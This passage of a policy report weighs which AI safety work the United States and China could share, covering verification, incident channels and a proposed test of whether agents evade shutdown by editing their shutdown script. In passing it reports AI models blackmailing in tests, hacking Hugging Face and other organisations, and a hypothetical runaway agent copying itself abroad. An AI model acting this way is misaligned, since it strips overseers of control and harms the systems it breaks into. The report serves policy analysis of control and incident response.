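The larger dangers are leaked secrets and sabotage. An inspector counting chips in a data centre may also notice how the building's security works, and engineers who design a checking device for a chip may need to know the chip in detail. A partner could also build in a "verification backdoor" that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. Joint development also makes each side more likely to trust the tools. The United States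 and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests, which helped advance arms control agreements.

Verification research may look safe to share partly because so little of it works yet. Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for checking computing use as being at an early stage, and mathematical proofs about software as inadequate for language models. Proof methods could uncover properties of a system that its developers didn't know about, which would make these methods riskier to share.

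Protocols are written procedures, such as a standard for reporting incidents or for protecting a model's weights from theft. They score well on risk because they mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to leak and no shared system to sabotage. If the two governments shared a standard for protecting weights, each would make it harder for its own spies to steal the other's.

The main danger with protocols is political, because states and companies use standard-setting to favour themselves. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of trade rules that require countries to adopt international standards. Chinese actors have pushed standards through a UN agency and then used these rules as cover to impose them on foreign companies in China. The researchers consider such abuse exceptional. For an agreement on control, however, a fight over wording could do more damage than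 a leak, because words like *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", are open to dispute.

Infrastructure is harder for rivals to share safely because it has so many uses. Researchers could use a shared computing cluster to study how models deceive people, but also to train a more dangerous model. Bucknall and colleagues argue, however, that a rival would find it hard to get ahead unnoticed on a shared cluster. Software for running tests is less of a problem, and Britain's AI safety institute already offers its own, called Inspect.

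Evaluations don't directly improve a model, but testers who want to know the most it can do have to find techniques that improve its performance. One such technique, telling the model to "think step by step", raised scores on many tasks, and developers later built it into some of their products. A good test for a dangerous skill can also help anyone who wants a model to have that skill measure their progress. Joint exercises may also require access to unreleased models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals avoid these problems by testing less sensitive things, such as whether a model produces false or biased content.

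RAND's analysts are more cautious. They think it may be safer for the United States to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss subjects such as risk management, red lines for dangerous behaviour and how to run a safety institute. They agree with Bucknall's group about protocols, but their advice would rule out most research on verification, at least for now. They also think the United States could learn from China, because all three AI regulations that China had in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

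### The locks on nuclear weapons

Both groups draw on the same precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did so because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons why this worked. Both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. RAND adds that American and Soviet specialists had already been in contact. Similar cooperation with China and Pakistan stalled for lack of such contact, although other circumstances tended to favour sharing. American policymakers also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons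 at a higher state of readiness, increasing the overall danger.

RAND concludes that American and Chinese experts should get to know each other now, in case their governments want to share something later. This is a good reason to hold official dialogues and Track II talks even if they produce nothing for years.

The Pakistani case suggests that sharing safety techniques could encourage riskier behavior. RAND compares these techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which can lead people to drive faster. If China's army had safer but still unreliable AI, it might use that AI where it had previously relied on people, and a failure there could start a crisis. RAND accepts that even nontechnical cooperation might have this effect.

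AI differs from the nuclear case in other ways. A lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, but training a model to follow instructions also makes it more useful. The United States already had a lock it could share, whereas nobody yet knows how to keep much more capable AI under control. The two countries would therefore have to do research together, which reveals more than handing over a basic design. Governments held the warheads, but companies build most advanced AI, and Chinese companies often publish their models' weights for anyone to download and modify. Limits on a model's permissions, which work outside the model, are closer to the nuclear lock than anything a developer does in training.

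The precedent is more helpful on whose control the technology serves. A better lock strengthened Moscow's control over its own officers, and Washington accepted that because the alternative was worse. An American who approves of that decision has already accepted the principle of helping a hostile government control its own dangerous machines. But some techniques for controlling AI, unlike the lock, could also help a government decide what its citizens can read.

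### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) would allow more technical exchange than RAND would. Under "AI safety in parallel", each country would work on safety at home but share both warnings about emerging threats and methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator's control.

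To decide what to share, Sheehan would compare a technique's effects on safety and on capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Sheehan thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Where the balance is less favourable, the two sides could share only general approaches to testing.

The principle is sensible, but nobody can calculate the percentages. For example, Kutasov and colleagues cut Claude's blackmail rate by about 70% on one set of tests, but that doesn't make the model 70% safer. The percentages also leave out how people would use the extra capability. A 2% gain might matter a great deal if it made cyberattacks easier.

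Sheehan doesn't expect the two sides to trust each other's promises, but over a long conversation specialists can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. Sheehan also thinks the United States should walk away if China offers safety measures only in exchange for chips, because a government that adopts such measures as a grudging concession is unlikely to carry them out well.

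Sheehan says that American officials could also learn from China's registration and testing of models, but that much of the Chinese system conflicts with American values on free speech. Chinese regulators first used these tools to control information, and have since applied them to companion chatbots and begun to apply them to agents. So dual use can also work in reverse, with tools for political control coming to serve safety.

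*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026) adopts Sheehan's parallel approach and suggests an agenda for it. Officials would discuss cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They would also exchange methods for testing models, aligning them and keeping them in safe environments. The talks would exclude export controls, restrictions on open-weight models and Chinese access to the best American models.

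MacCarthy and Schonander also partly blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks on a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want both sides to send senior officials and people who understand the technology. They treat the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model, because each country had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge and the two negotiated only when and how to say so.

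Their inclusion of alignment methods is harder to defend. They describe alignment as making models do what their users intend, but the same methods may work equally well for making models do what a regulator intends. Keeping export controls off the agenda would not prevent that use.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published shortly before the September talks, is more ambitious. It recommends that the two governments discuss slowing the development of the most advanced models, and proposes five outcomes: an "AI red phone" for urgent concerns, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a regular working group, a commitment to publish the latest research on alignment and control, and a joint statement by Trump and Xi. It also suggests that American officials begin with a technical briefing on an OpenAI model that had hacked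 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The proposal to publish control methods conflicts with RAND's advice. The think tank behind the proposal argues that a country gains no lasting advantage by keeping better control methods secret, because another country may then build a system that nobody can control. It would consider publishing even if China didn't reciprocate, partly because Chinese developers might build the methods into models that people everywhere download. RAND, which worried more about losing a technical lead, gave its advice in January 2025, before American companies disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems.

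The case for publishing is strong if loss of control is the greater danger. But the Center for American Progress limits the offer to alignment and control in order to protect other American technology from China, and alignment research is the part that would help a censor most.

### Designing an incident channel

In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the texts that ChinaTechNews quotes don't define an incident. Their earlier crisis lines didn't work well. According to War on the Rocks, they announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in April 1998 and agreed on a defence line in February 2008. Despite the presidential link, American officials had trouble reaching Chinese leaders after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001.

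American and Chinese security experts worry that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, AsiaOne reports in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Washington or Beijing could then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. According to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, the lack of a dedicated channel makes misinterpretation and escalation more likely.

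Logogram's contributors recommend a dedicated AI hotline that improves on earlier crisis hotlines in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Expertise matters because whoever answers may have to judge within minutes whether stolen model weights or a malfunctioning agent could explain an attack. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Hotline*, Lucy Luo argues that a new line should correct the faults of earlier crisis channels and meet the particular demands of frontier AI. Luo had previously studied whether such a hotline was feasible, according to her Carnegie Endowment profile, *Lucy Luo*.

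*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren, proposes a standing body to complement a hotline. It would start by developing shared definitions of AI risks and incidents. It would also exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review past incidents. Godek and Elmgren model it on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

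Agreeing on definitions will be difficult. An early argument for an AI hotline, published in Lawfare in June 2024, included two scenarios. In one, an American military drone malfunctions in the South China Sea. In the other, a civilian system in a third country starts accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. A rule requiring each government to report only its own systems would miss the second scenario. Washington and Moscow both knew what a detonation was, so they had an easier task in 1971, when they promised to notify each other of accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

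Recent proposals for US–China alerts about AI incidents define loosely which incidents qualify. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported a proposal in September for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. In October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a hotline for a major malfunction, a loss of control or another "serious incident" that threatens either country's security, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). Because *anquan*, the Chinese word for security, includes political security, both proposals could cover a chatbot that discusses Tiananmen more freely than Beijing allows.

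A definition based on what the system does would avoid most of this difficulty. For example, the two governments could count an event as an incident if an AI system acts without its operator's authorisation, the operator can't promptly stop it, and the effects reach the other country's computer networks or armed forces. This would include an agent that copied itself from an American company to servers in Shanghai, but not a chatbot that gave its usual answer about Tiananmen, since its operator could switch it off at any time.

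Other cases show where this definition needs refining. If a runaway agent flooded Chinese social media with political posts, both governments would want a call, though Beijing might care mostly about the posts. The Hugging Face intrusion would meet the definition only if its effects reached China, so any briefing about it would have to be voluntary. If criminals stole a model and used it to attack a power grid, the model might be doing exactly what its new operators wanted, so the governments would need a separate clause for theft.

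The government also needs to hear about incidents. Bucknall and colleagues point out that public AI incident databases rely on news reports, which miss whatever companies keep to themselves. They want any protocol to specify the type and size of incident that requires a report, what the report should contain and who should receive it. Without such reports, an American official might first learn about a runaway agent during a call with a Chinese official.

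### Three projects and a fifth question

The four risks in Bucknall's framework don't include how a government might use the results against its own citizens. RAND raises this concern about RLHF but doesn't apply it to every project. This report therefore adds a fifth question to the table below, which asks whether the project would also improve political content control. The ratings in the table are also this report's own.

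The first project is a shared test of whether AI models evade human control. Each laboratory gives an agent a long task on an isolated computer, orders it to stop when it is halfway through, and leaves the shutdown script where the agent can edit it. The laboratories test their own models and exchange only the test and the scores. The second project is a method for training a model to obey a written specification, such as "stop when your operator tells you to". The third is a protocol for who should notify whom about an AI incident, and how quickly.

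| | Test for evasion | Method for training obedience | Incident protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advances AI capabilities globally** | Low: it measures models without improving them | High: models that follow instructions are more useful | Very low |
| **Helps the rival more** | Moderate: the score could guide someone who wants an evasive agent | Moderate to high: whoever has the weaker method gains more | Low |
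| **Exposes secrets** | Low, if each side tests at home | Moderate: companies would reveal how they train models | Low to write, higher to use, since a report may reveal a weakness |
| **Gives openings for harm** | Low, if each side tests at home | Moderate: shared training data could hide a backdoor | Low, apart from false reports |
| **Improves political content control** | Very little | Potentially a great deal | Depends on the definition of an incident |

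Judged by the original four risks, the incident protocol ranks first, the test second and the training method last. This ranking fits Bucknall's preference for protocols over evaluations and RAND's preference for nontechnical subjects.

The fifth question puts the test first. A censor learns nothing useful from whether an agent stopped halfway through a task, and Chinese companies already have question banks for checking political answers. The protocol drops to second because "incident" might include forbidden content. An American company might then have to warn Beijing that its model was producing such content, and perhaps identify the accounts spreading it. If the definition covered only runaway systems, the protocol would rank first again.

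The training method still ranks last, but the fifth question makes the case against sharing it much stronger, because a Chinese developer could replace the instruction about stopping with one about Taiwan and run the same procedure. Without that question, the method might pass Sheehan's comparison. It is the only one of the three projects that would directly make a model safer, and Americans might well want China to have it if the gain in capability were small.

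How much this would help a censor depends on what Chinese developers can already do. The Minzu University model gives approved political answers without American help, so a slightly better method for training chatbots would add little. A method that made trained behavior persist when a model acts as an agent would add more, because Ozerov found that Chinese models typically followed the official line less closely inside coding software. Unfortunately, people worried about loss of control also want this improvement most.

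The partners could try to limit the method to examples of models accepting shutdown. A censor would have little use for such examples, but they might not work well. Kutasov and colleagues got much better results by teaching Claude ethical reasons than by training it only on narrow examples of refusal.

The fifth question also changes how projects within Bucknall's four areas should be assessed. Testing models for false or biased content is fairly safe on the original four risks because it exposes no military secrets. But if the United States and China did this testing together, it would lead directly to arguments about Xinjiang and Taiwan, and a better test could help a regulator find unapproved answers. A mechanism that proves which data a company used to train its model could help a treaty inspector, but it could also help a censor check whether the company left out banned sources. Research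 on marking AI-generated content, another form of verification on Bucknall's list, could help a government trace political satire.

Verifying how much computing power someone has used does well on all five questions. The measurement is the same for a model that recites Party doctrine and one that criticises it, and it is almost no use to a censor. But it doesn't make any model easier to stop, and neither does the test for evasion or the incident protocol. The two governments would learn about a problem from these projects, but each would still have to fix it on its own, with training methods it might not want to share.
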